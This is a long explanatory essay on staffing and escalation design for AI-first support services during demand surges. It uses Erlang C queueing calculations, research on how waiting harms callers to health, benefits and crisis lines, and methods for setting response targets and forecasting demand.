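# Designing escalation from AI to human responders when demand surges

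## What an AI-first support service is, and what a surge does to its queue

In an AI-first support service, an AI answers every contact and human staff take only the contacts that the AI passes to them. Shops run refund desks this way, and benefits offices, health advice lines and crisis lines have begun to adopt similar arrangements. Passing a person from the AI to a human responder is called escalation. The arrangement is quick and cheap as long as few people need a human. A surge is a rise in demand faster than the service can add responders. It causes trouble because the AI can take on hundreds of extra conversations within minutes, but a team of people cannot.

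Support services put machines in front of their staff long before language models existed. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, reported that in many banking call centres about 80% of callers served themselves through recorded menus and never spoke to anyone. Modern chatbots handle a much wider range of requests, but the structure is the same. *Customer Service Operations* (Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, 2026) describes the chatbot as a gatekeeper that can take a virtually unlimited number of inquiries for a fixed development cost, with a limited number of costlier human experts behind it.

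### The path of one contact

A person opens a chat window or calls a number, and the AI replies at once. The AI may solve the problem, which ends the contact. It may escalate to a human because the person asked for one, because it can't handle the request, or because something in the conversation suggests risk or distress. Or the person may give up and leave without help.

How often each of these happens varies widely between services. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, covering 11,069 customer chats that an AI handled under human supervision. The AI finished 35.0% of them with no escalation. In 12.3%, the supervising worker took over before the monitoring algorithm had reacted, often at early signs of frustration or technical trouble. The algorithm triggered the escalation in the remaining chats, roughly half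 of the total. A human was already watching each chat, so escalating took little extra effort. A service whose customers must join a queue to reach a human has good reason to escalate less readily.

People who give up on the AI are easy to miss, since a chat that falls silent looks much the same whether the person got an answer or lost patience. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, a company that sells AI customer service agents. More than half said they would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away, and more than half admitted to trying to get around a chatbot. Stated patience in a vendor's poll is weak evidence of behaviour, but the poll suggests that some people leave before the AI has helped them, and that people who demand a human whether or not they need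 one are a second source of escalations.

After escalation the person joins the human queue. If a responder is free, the conversation starts immediately. Otherwise the person waits, and may leave before a responder answers, which is called abandonment. Some people who abandon come back later, as do some whose problem the responder did not solve. Each new attempt of either kind is called a redial, and redials matter a good deal in a surge. Gans and colleagues drew essentially this process for telephone calls, with loops running from abandonment and from finished calls back to the entrance.

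### What a wait means at different desks

Waiting at a refund desk mostly causes annoyance and some financial loss, and lawmakers treat the wait as a consumer rights issue. California's new statute (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026) requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else offer an appointment within one business day. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027 (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). It excuses firms during emergencies, telecommunications outages and other unforeseen circumstances, which are among the most common causes of a surge.

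Claimants rely on benefits offices for rent and food money, and a missed deadline can cost them weeks of income. The US Social Security Administration reported in *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) that the average time to answer on its national phone line was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and that call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls. These are the agency's own figures, and they followed complaints about staffing cuts and long waits, which ABC News reported in June in *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). Gans and colleagues point out that the average time to answer excludes the time people waited before hanging up, so it means little without the abandonment rate.

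A caller to a health line may get worse while waiting, and often cannot tell whether that will happen. A committee analysis for the California Assembly identified healthcare, legal rights and disputed debts as areas where an endless loop of automated replies is particularly harmful. But the statute exempts hospitals' communications about care, so the 15-minute rule does not cover some of the most serious waits.

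On a crisis line, some callers are thinking about killing themselves that night. Someone who hangs up may not try again, and the service may never learn what happened. An appointment the next business day is fine for a refund query, but not for these callers. The mathematics of the queue is the same at all four desks, but they differ in how much harm each minute of waiting can do and whether the service can make up for a lost contact.

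### The quantities that describe the queue

Five quantities are enough to describe the human queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of people who reach it per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number of people one responder can handle per hour, so the mean handling time is 1/μ hours. A team with c responders on duty can handle cμ people per hour, and utilisation, λ/(cμ), is the share of that capacity that arrivals take up. The other two quantities are the abandonment rate and the redial rate.

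As a running example, suppose an AI holds 1,000 conversations an hour and escalates 60 of them, or 6%. Of those 60, 6 are urgent, 12 serious and 42 routine. Twenty-four responders are on duty and a conversation takes 20 minutes on average, so μ is 3 an hour and total capacity is 24 × 3 = 72 an hour. Utilisation is 60/72, or 83%. The team looks comfortable, with one responder in six free on average.

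In an AI-first service, the number of requests reaching the human queues depends on how well the AI performs, whereas in most queues the manager has little control over arrivals. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service in which every task goes to a chatbot first and the tasks it fails to resolve go to human queues. Under its condition for the humans to keep up, the total work reaching them must not exceed the time they have available. The work from each type of request is the number that arrive, times the share the chatbot cannot resolve at its best, times the time a human needs for one. In the running example, the 60 escalations each hour bring 20 hours of work, and the 24 responders have 24 hours available.

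The human queue can surge even when total demand doesn't change. If the AI begins to escalate 7.2% of conversations instead of 6%, perhaps because it handles a new benefit rule poorly, the responders receive 72 people an hour, the same as if 20% more people had contacted the service. Smaller increases can also compound. If conversations and the escalation rate each rise by 10%, the responders receive 72.6 people an hour, which is already above capacity.

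### How long people wait

The standard formula for the wait goes back to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang, who worked on telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Call centres know it as Erlang C:

W = C/(cμ − λ)

Here W is the mean wait and C is the probability that a newcomer has to wait because every responder is busy. The denominator is spare capacity, the number of extra people per hour the team could handle.

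Finding C takes the most work. A convenient route starts from a simpler quantity, E(k), the probability that all k responders are busy in a service where anyone who finds them busy leaves at once. Write a for λ/μ, the amount of work arriving, measured in responders. Start from 1/E(0) = 1 and apply

1/E(k) = 1 + (k/a) × 1/E(k − 1)

once for each responder. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the last step: 1/C is the difference between the final two values, 1/E(c) − 1/E(c − 1).

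In the running example, a is 60/3 = 20. Twenty-four rounds give 1/E(23) = 11.77 and 1/E(24) = 15.13. The difference is 3.355, so C is 1/3.355 = 0.298, which means about three people in ten have to wait. Spare capacity is 72 − 60 = 12 an hour, so the mean wait is 0.298/12 of an hour, or 1.5 minutes.

If demand rises by 15%, to 1,150 conversations and 69 escalations an hour, the arriving work is enough to occupy 23 responders. The last two values become 6.698 and 7.989, and C becomes 0.774. Spare capacity falls to 3 escalations an hour, so the mean wait is 0.774/3 of an hour, or 15.5 minutes, ten times as long as before.

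The table repeats this calculation at several levels of demand. Its last column shows the share of people who wait longer than 15 minutes, California's limit for a refund desk. In the same model, the share who wait longer than a time T is C × e^(−(cμ − λ)T), a result Gans and colleagues also set out.

| Conversations per hour | Escalations per hour (λ) | Utilisation | Chance of waiting (C) | Spare capacity per hour | Mean wait | Share waiting over 15 min |
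|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 83% | 0.30 | 12 | 1.5 min | 1.5% |
| 1,050 | 63 | 88% | 0.42 | 9 | 2.8 min | 4.5% |
| 1,100 | 66 | 92% | 0.58 | 6 | 5.8 min | 13% |
| 1,150 | 69 | 96% | 0.77 | 3 | 15.5 min | 37% |
| 1,183 | 71 | 99% | 0.92 | 1 | 55 min | 72% |
| 1,200 | 72 | 100% | – | 0 | no steady state | – |

The last column matters most for the urgent group. If responders take people strictly in order of arrival, an urgent person waits more than 15 minutes about once every eleven hours at normal demand, and about five times every two hours when demand is 15% above normal.

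### Why the wait climbs so steeply

Waits are longer in the lower rows of the table because more people are already in line, not because responders work more slowly. When all 24 responders are busy, a conversation ends every 50 seconds on average, whether there are 60 escalations an hour or 69. A newcomer who has to wait has, on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) people ahead, where ρ is utilisation. At 83% utilisation that is 5 people, so six conversations must end before the newcomer is served, which takes five minutes at 50 seconds each. At 96% there are 23 people ahead, and the average wait is 20 minutes.

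The line gets so long because people do not arrive evenly. Even at a steady average of 60 an hour, some ten-minute stretches bring 5 people and others 15, and each bunch leaves a small backlog. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (Yang and Liu, 2026) applies the same formula to requests queueing for the computers that run language models, and traces the wait to how fast a backlog clears. Busy responders finish helping cμ people an hour while λ new ones join, so the backlog shrinks only by the difference. If the difference is 12 people an hour, a backlog of six clears in half an hour. If it is 3, the same backlog takes two hours to clear, and by then another bunch has usually arrived.

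Quiet spells cannot make up for this, because a responder who sits idle for ten minutes cannot save those minutes for the next rush. Even at 1,200 conversations an hour, where arrivals only equal capacity, there is no spare capacity to recover the lost time, so the queue keeps drifting upward and has no steady state.

Real data have the same shape as the formula's curve. Gans and colleagues reproduce a plot of each hour's average wait against how busy the staff were, for 3,867 hours at one fairly small call centre in 1999. The points scatter widely, but averaging neighbouring points gives a curve that is nearly flat at low utilisation and then rises sharply.

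### When arrivals pass capacity

Erlang C doesn't apply to demand beyond the last row of the table, but we can estimate the queue by subtraction. Suppose a storm or a system failure raises demand by half for three hours. The responders receive 90 people an hour and finish 72, so the queue grows by 18 an hour and reaches about 54. Someone who joins at that point waits about 45 minutes. When demand returns to normal, the team can clear only 12 people an hour from the queue, so clearing all 54 takes another four and a half hours. The three-hour surge therefore causes seven and a half hours of long waits, most of them after the surge has ended.

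Hiring does not help on this timescale. Gans and colleagues estimate that recruiting and training a new call centre worker takes two or three months, sometimes much longer. The AI still responds fluently and without delay to all 1,500 conversations an hour, so a person who arrives during the surge discovers the problem only when told to wait for a human.

These calculations leave out the people who lose patience and hang up. When they do, the line gets shorter for everyone else, which is why no real queue grows forever. But a service can therefore report tolerable waits while losing many of the people it exists to help. Some staffing formulas allow for abandonment, and planners who expect to run near capacity need them.

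By contrast, redials lengthen the wait. Suppose one in ten people responders answer comes back with the problem unsolved, and the AI escalates each of them again. The 60 original arrivals become 60/0.9, or about 67 an hour, and the mean wait rises from 1.5 minutes to about 7. If one in five comes back, arrivals reach 75 an hour and exceed the team's capacity, even though the number of original arrivals hasn't changed. A tired team that rushes its conversations during a surge can cause this by leaving more problems unsolved.

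Erlang C also assumes that arrivals are random but steady on average, that handling times vary in a particular way (many short, a few very long), and that the queue has had time to settle. Settling takes many hours near full utilisation, so the 15.5 minutes in the example applies when demand stays 15% high all day. A one-hour surge of the same size ends before the queue gets that long. The subtraction above is the better guide for a short, sharp surge, and the table is better for a slow rise towards capacity.

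Designing such a service means answering several questions, roughly in this order. How does each minute of waiting affect people, and how many people will need a human in a given hour? How many responders does that take? How can the AI tell who needs a human, and how sure should it be before it escalates when the line is already long? Who should be helped first, and what should happen to everyone else until a human takes over? What happens if the human responders are no longer there?

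## Measuring what waiting does to people

Waiting harms people in two ways. Their situation can get worse during the wait, or they can give up and go without help. A service has to estimate both harms separately for each urgency class before it can decide how quickly a human should answer. An urgency class is a group of people whose waiting the service judges equally harmful. The classes in the running example are urgent, serious and routine.

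Hospital researchers have measured the first kind of harm in millions of patients, though for waits of hours rather than minutes. There is less evidence about people who give up, and most of it comes from benefits offices and health lines. For crisis lines, researchers know a fair amount about how callers feel after a counsellor answers, but almost nothing about how a longer wait affects them.

### Hours of delay in emergency departments

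The firmest numbers come from England. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton and colleagues, 2022) covers everyone admitted to a ward from the country's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018, about 5.2 million people. It compares deaths within 30 days with the number a statistical model predicted from each patient's age, sex, deprivation, other illnesses and time of arrival, and from how crowded the department was. Deaths rose steadily relative to the prediction from five hours after arrival up to twelve hours, where accurate records stopped. The biggest step was an 8% rise among patients who waited six to eight hours. The American College of Emergency Physicians gives 10% for waits of eight to twelve hours in its summary of the study. Jones and colleagues estimate one extra death for every 82 patients whose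 move to a ward came later than six to eight hours after arrival.

Newer studies also link longer emergency department stays to higher mortality. The UK Office for National Statistics' *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million patients, including those who went home. Patients who spent three hours in the department had 1.1 times the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving as similar patients who spent two hours. The odds were 1.6 times as high after six hours and 2.1 times as high after twelve. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, looked only at the time patients waited for a bed after doctors had assessed them, a wait that serves no medical purpose. Among 49,034 medical admissions at three English hospitals, each extra four hours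 of this wait was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days. In a follow-up article for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, Howlett and colleagues estimated one extra death for every 69 patients who waited more than four hours for a bed.

None of these studies assigned patients to wait, so none can show that waiting killed them. Moulton told Relias Media, in *Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients*, that cause and effect is very difficult to prove with so many other factors at work. Those factors can bias the results in either direction. Hospitals hurry their sickest patients through, which makes short waits look dangerous. *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department* found that patients who reached intensive care within four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences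 between the patients. Frail or confused patients can also take longer to move, which makes long waits look worse than they are. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients*, a study of 6,170 people, found that those who reached the ward after four hours were more confused and had more other illnesses. Their 30-day mortality was 44% higher even after adjustment for both, but adjustment can't remove the effect of differences the researchers didn't measure.

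These results apply only partly to a remote queue. They support the idea that risk grows gradually as a delay gets longer, but they provide little evidence about delays of only minutes. In the ONS analysis, risk didn't rise before about two hours. In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, a 2011 study of emergency patients, the delay before a doctor's first assessment didn't predict death in hospital, even after the researchers allowed for how ill people were on arrival.

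ONS estimates that 0.8% of 80-year-olds who spent two hours in the department died within 30 days. If the third hour raised their odds of death by a tenth, as it did for patients overall, their risk would rise by about 0.08 percentage points. Assuming the wait caused the increase and the risk rose evenly over the hour, an extra 15 minutes would mean roughly one more death for every 5,000 people of that age. For 40-year-olds, the figure is closer to one in 40,000. So 15 minutes on hold probably does little direct medical harm to most callers to a health line.

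There are two exceptions. ONS left out the 1.5% of patients whom staff had marked as needing immediate care, because so many of them died soon after arriving, so the calculation doesn't cover people like them. Also, nobody can see a person on hold turn grey or collapse, as a nurse can in a waiting room, so a caller whose condition becomes an emergency during the wait keeps the same place in line.

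Howlett and colleagues also found that each four hours of waiting for a bed was associated with 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards, so delayed patients used up more of the capacity that everyone else was waiting for. If waiting had even a small effect of this kind on a helpline, long waits would make later waits longer. In the running example, suppose that callers who have waited are more upset and have more to explain, so the average conversation goes from 20 minutes to 22. Capacity falls from 72 people an hour to about 65, and with the same 60 arrivals an hour the mean wait rises from 1.5 minutes to more than 6.

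### Hanging up on a health line

England's NHS 111 telephone service gives urgent medical advice. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers, about 18%, hung up before a health adviser answered. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) used linked health records in Bradford to follow some of them. It compared 19,056 calls that ended before anyone assessed the caller with 168,609 that an adviser dealt with. The outcome was an emergency department visit in the next 72 hours for a problem that needed the department's facilities.

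Of the callers who got through, 18% made such a visit, compared with 5.8% of those who hung up. Among callers who had not yet gone, those who had hung up were about a third as likely to go in any given hour as those who had spoken to an adviser (hazard ratio 0.32, adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and time of call). The callers who hung up and later made a visit did so after a median of 10 hours, compared with 8 hours for those who got through.

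If the people who hung up had been as ill as those who got through, about 3,400 of them would have needed an emergency department, but only 1,099 went. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because people with milder problems are more likely to give up, and some may have used the service's website or seen their own doctor instead. Pilbery and colleagues could not tell how ill the people who hung up were, because nobody had assessed them. Their method also identified people only through another call to the service in the previous year or the following month, so it missed about a fifth of those who hung up. Still, a fair number of people with serious problems seem to have delayed care or gone without it, and we do not know what happened to them after 72 hours. Of those who hung up, 55% lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, compared with 50% of those who got through.

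The study compares hanging up with getting through, so it doesn't show how much worse a twenty-minute wait is than a five-minute one. It does suggest that on a health line, more harm comes from callers hanging up than from their conditions worsening on hold. Callers who hang up may try again. In *Callers' attitudes and experiences of UK breastfeeding helpline support*, a 2013 study, 75% of the people interviewed said that someone had answered on their first attempt. Others described long holds and calling over several days, and a few said that not knowing whether anyone would answer worried them.

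### Missing a benefits interview

The clearest case of a queue causing legally recognisable harm is in Missouri. People who apply there for SNAP, the federal food benefits programme once known as food stamps, must complete an interview. Under a federal waiver, the state does not have to schedule the interview and instead sends a letter telling the applicant to call within five days. Applicants who have not completed an interview within 30 days of applying can lose their claim.

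*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes *Holmes v. Knodell*, the lawsuit that resulted from the badly congested line, and data from the case. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Some plaintiffs called ten to twenty times without success, and legal aid workers waited for hours before the line cut them off. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning the state turned people down for missing a step such as the interview, without establishing whether they qualified.

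The judge ruled that this violated procedural due process, the constitutional requirement that a state follow fair procedures before it takes away something a person is entitled to. The court reasoned that applicants were losing benefits because the state had given them no workable way to be interviewed, whatever the merits of their claims. Daw and colleagues believe this is the first time a court has found that an operational system, in this case a call centre, violated due process. The harm came from having too few staff for the number of calls, not from any single unlawful rule, which makes it much harder to fix than a rule the state could delete.

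The ruling gives designers a principle but sets no numerical standard. Daw and colleagues note that federal rules require the interview to take place within 30 days but don't specify how easily an applicant must be able to get one. They add that procedural denial rates are also high elsewhere, such as around 30% in Los Angeles in 2018 and 2019. Missouri had estimated that it would need more than 400 staff on interview calls alone to meet the usual private-sector standard of answering 80% of calls within two minutes, but it had 200 to 300, who also had other work. Daw and colleagues fitted a queueing model to the state's data and found cheaper combinations of changes.

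Waiting does a different sort of harm here, because an applicant who spends an hour on hold loses time and perhaps phone credit, but not the benefit, as long as some call succeeds before the deadline. That makes the abandonment rate per call a misleading measure. If every call had an independent 68% chance of success, three attempts would get about 97% of people through and hardly anyone would fail ten times, but some people did. One reason is that the 32% leaves out calls that never reached the interview queue. Another is probably that the same obstacles, such as a shift that coincides with opening hours or a prepaid phone, get in the way each time. An office should therefore count the share of *applicants* who complete an interview in time, and treat someone with two days left as more urgent than someone with twenty-five.

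There is also experimental evidence that easier access changes who gets benefits. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6%. Missouri's waiver set up a similar arrangement, which depends on someone answering the calls.

### What an answered crisis call achieves

Most people feel better after talking to a crisis counsellor. A scoping review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, identified nine studies of telephone lifelines, in countries including the United States, Britain, Taiwan and Lebanon, and every one found less suicidal distress after the call. Most such studies compare callers before and after the call, and people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Longer-term evidence is sparse. *The Effectiveness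 of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review from 2020, found only two randomised trials, and only one measured anything beyond immediate effects. That trial compared four programmes for people who had already got through, so it provides no evidence on what happens to those who don't. The review also covers a follow-up of 654 callers to the US lifeline whom counsellors had referred for care. About 42% had taken up the referral some two weeks later.

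Two recent American studies disagree about whether crisis lines prevent deaths. Both study the July 2022 launch of 988, a three-digit number that replaced the lifeline's ten-digit one and came with a large increase in funding.

The first appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that the researchers used trends since 1999 to project suicides among people aged 15 to 34. Between July 2022 and December 2024 there were 35,529 suicides, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%) and 10.6% below in the ten where answered calls grew least (by 24%).

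Several checks support the result. Suicides fell less among people over 65, who use the lifeline less, and England, which had no comparable change, saw no similar fall among the young. Leaving the pandemic years out of the projection made little difference. But the comparison of states is weaker than it looks. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a policy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American, in *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, that states where 988 grew fastest may also be the ones investing most in suicide prevention generally. Extending a straight line through the two groups of states gives a fall of about 9% in a state where answered calls had not grown at all, so most of the 11% may have had other causes. More recent data also don't fit a simple link between calls and deaths well. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as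 Demand Grows*, contacts with the lifeline rose another 15% in the year to March 2026, while provisional figures for 2025 show suicide deaths roughly level.

The second study bears more directly on waiting. Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, sorted states by how many calls their own centres had failed to answer before 988 launched. States that had missed the most calls answered many more after the launch, but suicides did not fall faster there than elsewhere. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest short-run effect of answering more calls on suicides.

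I would put more weight on Hansen and colleagues, since a gap that existed before the launch is a better basis for comparison than growth that coincided with other changes. But their result does not mean that answering calls is pointless. The lifeline passes calls that local centres miss to national backup centres, so some calls that a state failed to answer probably reached a counsellor elsewhere after a short delay. The study may therefore compare quick local answers with slower distant ones. It also counts suicides across the whole population, including many people who may never have called, and that total could hide an effect on young people alone.

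### What a crisis caller's wait does

No published study appears to link how long crisis callers wait to what happens to them. The lifeline's own measures don't track what happens to callers either. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, lists those measures as the number of contacts, the share that counsellors answer and the average time to answer.

The closest research concerns people who got through. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, analysed 6,207 first conversations on a Hong Kong text line, where people waited 13 minutes on average. They used a language model to track how positive or negative each person's messages were. Mood worsened in 18% of conversations, and the people in those conversations were more likely to have reported suicidal thoughts and much more likely to leave abruptly.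 Fu and colleagues recorded the queue time but do not report it among the factors linked to worsening mood. However, before the analysis they dropped every session with fewer than four exchanges, two-thirds of the total, which would have excluded anyone who gave up because of the wait.

An Australian survey has the same limitation. *Young People's Satisfaction With the Online Mental Health Service eheadspace* (Rickwood, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) reports replies from 2,280 users, over half of whom had waited more than five minutes and one of whom had waited 106 minutes. Users who had longer sessions and more interaction with the clinician tended to be more satisfied, but the summary of results does not mention the wait. Only 8.7% of eligible users replied, and all of them had eventually reached someone. *Who Seeks Help from Live Chat Services?* profiles young people who used a national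 chat service. It reports that about a quarter came back for another chat, but nobody measured how the young people fared afterwards.

Anonymity is the main obstacle. Many people use crisis lines because they can stay anonymous, so researchers have no name to look up in hospital or death records. People who hang up leave even less information. GAO notes that a lost contact may mean a change of mind or a technical fault, and the log looks the same in both cases. Waits are also longest when staff are fewest or demand is highest, and people who call then may differ from those who call at other times.

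Death is also rare, even among crisis callers, so a study would have to be very large. Suppose one caller in 1,000 died within a year, and a long wait raised that by a fifth. Researchers would need more than 400,000 callers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The US lifeline receives that many contacts in about two months, so the difficulty is linking them to records.

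A crisis line could still learn a lot without names. The Hong Kong service recognises returning users by a scrambled version of their internet address or account number, so it could count how many people who left the queue came back, and how soon. Arrivals also bunch at random, so a person who joins just after a bunch waits longer than one who joins just before it, for reasons unrelated to their distress. Comparing such people within the same hour of the week would remove much of the bias in the hospital studies.

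### Waiting at a refund desk

A shop can measure harm much more easily than a crisis line can. It can check customers' accounts to see whether people who waited came back with the same problem, asked for a refund or stopped buying. It can also give a random half of customers with routine requests a slightly longer wait and compare what the two groups do over the next few months. That experiment would be indefensible on a crisis line. The results would be specific to that shop, since patience depends on what people are buying and where else they can go.

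Without such data, companies fall back on conventions that don't mark the point at which harm begins. For example, Missouri used a benchmark of answering 80% of calls within two minutes, and California has a 15-minute limit.

### A target for each class

A target needs a time limit and the share of people who should be answered within it, because no queue with random arrivals can guarantee any limit to everyone. The table sets a target for each class in the running example. The last two columns show how many people the 24 responders would answer in time if they took everyone in order of arrival. We calculated these figures with the previous section's formula for long waits.

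| Class | Who is in it | Target | Answered in time at 1,000 conversations an hour | At 1,150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | People who may be in danger now | 95% within 2 minutes | 80% | 30% |
| Serious | People whose illness may worsen, or who have a benefits deadline within days | 90% within 10 minutes | 96% | 53% |
| Routine | Refunds and general questions | 80% within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 98.5% | 63% |

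The urgent target is a judgement. The US lifeline sends an unanswered call to a backup centre after two minutes, and officials told GAO that they chose this limit to balance a short wait against the chance of reaching a local counsellor. The lifeline allows five minutes for texts and chats. The urgent target is the same for calls, texts and chats, because a person in danger is no safer typing than calling. The case for a strict limit rests on the likely benefit of talking to someone, the chance that a person who leaves will not return, and the small amount of staff time needed. Six urgent conversations an hour take two hours of work, about a twelfth of what the team can do.

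The target for serious cases has more data behind it, but the data support having a target more than they support setting it at ten minutes. Pilbery and colleagues give good reason to think that some people who hang up go without care they need, and the Missouri case shows what happens to applicants who never get through. On the hospital evidence alone, a half-hour wait would be acceptable for most people in this class, but the target should be shorter because they may leave. Ten minutes is acceptable for a service that can ring people back, while one that doesn't know who its callers are should aim for five.

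The routine target follows California's rule, with a share chosen by judgement. A company with good records could use its own figure instead.

At normal demand, the team comfortably meets the serious and routine targets but misses the urgent one, and about one urgent person an hour waits longer than two minutes. When demand is 15% higher, the team misses all three targets, and nearly five urgent people an hour wait that long.

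## Forecasting how many people will need a human

Whether the team can meet its targets depends on how many people reach the human queue each hour. A forecast needs three numbers: how many people contact the service, what share of them ask for a person straight away, and what share of the rest the AI cannot help and escalates. Write N for contacts per hour, q for the share who ask at once, and f for the share of the others whom the AI escalates. Then

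λ = N × (q + (1 − q) × f)

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) split the demand for live agents the same way when they estimated staffing costs in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*. In the running example, if 20 of the 1,000 people an hour ask for a person immediately (q = 2%) and the AI escalates 40 of the other 980 (f = 4.1%), the two groups make up the 60 arrivals.

### Why people ask for a person

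Kagan and colleagues first surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service contact. Nearly 80% of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of people who used a live agent. But only 34% to 42% of chatbot users said their problem was solved, compared with 79% to 87% of those who used a live agent. Those chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

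The researchers then had participants choose repeatedly between two routes. One was a short line for a live agent who always solved the problem. The other was an immediate chatbot that might fail, in which case the participant had to join the line for an agent. Participants earned the same pay either way and had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so they had a reason to pick the faster route.

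Let B be the time the chatbot takes, p its chance of success, W the wait for an agent and S the agent's handling time. Going straight to an agent takes W + S. Trying the chatbot first takes B + (1 − p)(W + S) on average, so it is faster when B is less than p(W + S). For example, if B, W and S are each 20 seconds and p is 75%, trying the chatbot first takes 30 seconds on average, while going straight to an agent takes 40.

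When the chatbot route was faster, the share of participants choosing it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than this arithmetic predicts for people who only want to save time. Most of this reluctance persisted when the researchers removed the labels and showed two unnamed routes, so it had little to do with machines. People disliked being transferred partway through and not knowing how long the whole process would take. When two routes were identical except for the label on the first server, 49 of 100 people picked the one marked as human. The chatbot label put people off only when the researchers doubled all the times.

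So some people will ask for a human even when the AI would be quicker on average, and a better AI will shrink that group but not eliminate it. Two simple changes also shrank it. Showing the average total time for each route raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 points at the longer durations. At the shorter durations, a chatbot that admitted when it couldn't solve a problem attracted more people than one that always offered an answer. Both changes make sense at a refund desk, but on a crisis line, a message about how much time the AI saves could discourage someone from asking for a person they need.

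The waits in these experiments lasted seconds or a minute or two, and nobody had a real problem to solve, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to a real service, though their direction probably will. The inequality also implies that q depends on the queue. When W rises and people can see it, the AI becomes the better choice for more of them, and some who would have asked for a person stay with the AI. A service that hides the wait loses this reduction in demand for human responders.

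### Four kinds of surge

Surges differ in how much warning planners get and in which of the three numbers rise. The daily cycle raises N at predictable hours. Publicity or a planned event raises N on a date someone chose. A disaster or a high-profile death raises N without warning. A fault in the AI raises f, usually q too, and often N at the same time.

### The daily cycle, and the calls nobody answers

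The best recent data on the daily cycle come from China's national mental health support line, 12356, which opened in May 2025. Zhang and Ouyang (2026), in *Mental Health Support Hotlines as Capacity-Limited Services*, analysed 163 days of records from one of its sites. The phone system logged 68,371 call attempts, of which operators answered and assessed 14,676 (21%). About two-thirds of attempts came between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m., when operators reached fewer than one in ten.

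| Time of day | Attempts per hour | Share not assessed | Estimated share of those involving suicidal thoughts | Estimated number per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 16 | 54% | 8.1% | 6 |
| 5 p.m. to midnight | 28 | 92% | 9.3% | 17 |
| Midnight to 8 a.m. | 10 | 91% | 16.3% | 12 |
| Whole day | 17 | 79% | 10.6% | 35 |

If the running example followed the same daily pattern and averaged 60 escalations an hour over the full day, about 96 people an hour would need a human in the evening and 34 overnight. A team of 24 on every shift would be overwhelmed every evening and half idle every night. This surge is the easiest to handle because the planner can move staff to meet it.

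The last two columns are estimates, because nobody spoke to these callers. For each assessed call, the operator recorded the type of problem and the severity of the crisis on a five-level scale, from no suicidal thoughts to an attempt in progress. Zhang and Ouyang fitted a statistical model in which the number of call attempts, the mix of problems and the severity vary together over the months and the hours of the day. The model uses the calls that operators assessed at a given time to estimate the mix among those they missed. Overnight, for example, an estimated 16.3% of the 11,907 unassessed call attempts involved suicidal thoughts, or about 1,940 over the study period. The total for all three parts of the day is 5,682, or about 35 a day.

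The method relies on the strong assumption that, at any given time, whether an operator assesses a call is unrelated to what the call is about. That would hold if operators picked up the next call and everyone were equally willing to wait. The true number is above 35 if people in crisis give up sooner than others calling at the same hour, and below 35 if they wait longer. If missed callers were only half as likely to be suicidal as those assessed at the same hour, the figure would be about 17 a day.

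Zhang and Ouyang tested moderate departures from the assumption and still found a higher share of suicidal callers among missed calls than the 8.5% among assessed calls. Their 95% interval for the total, 5,167 to 6,163, accounts for random variation but not for the assumption being wrong. The overnight figure is also based on little data, because operators assessed only about seven calls a night. The figures count call attempts, so one person who redials five times can be counted five times.

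Even with those doubts, the study shows why a forecast built from answered calls would underestimate both how many people need help and how serious their problems are. Answered calls at this site came disproportionately from the daytime, when more callers wanted information about services. Evening callers were more often students, people living alone and people who said they felt lonely or hopeless.

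An AI-first service has an advantage here because the AI talks to everyone. The service has a record of what people said even when no human was free, so it doesn't have to infer this from other callers. It still has to guess about people who leave before saying much.

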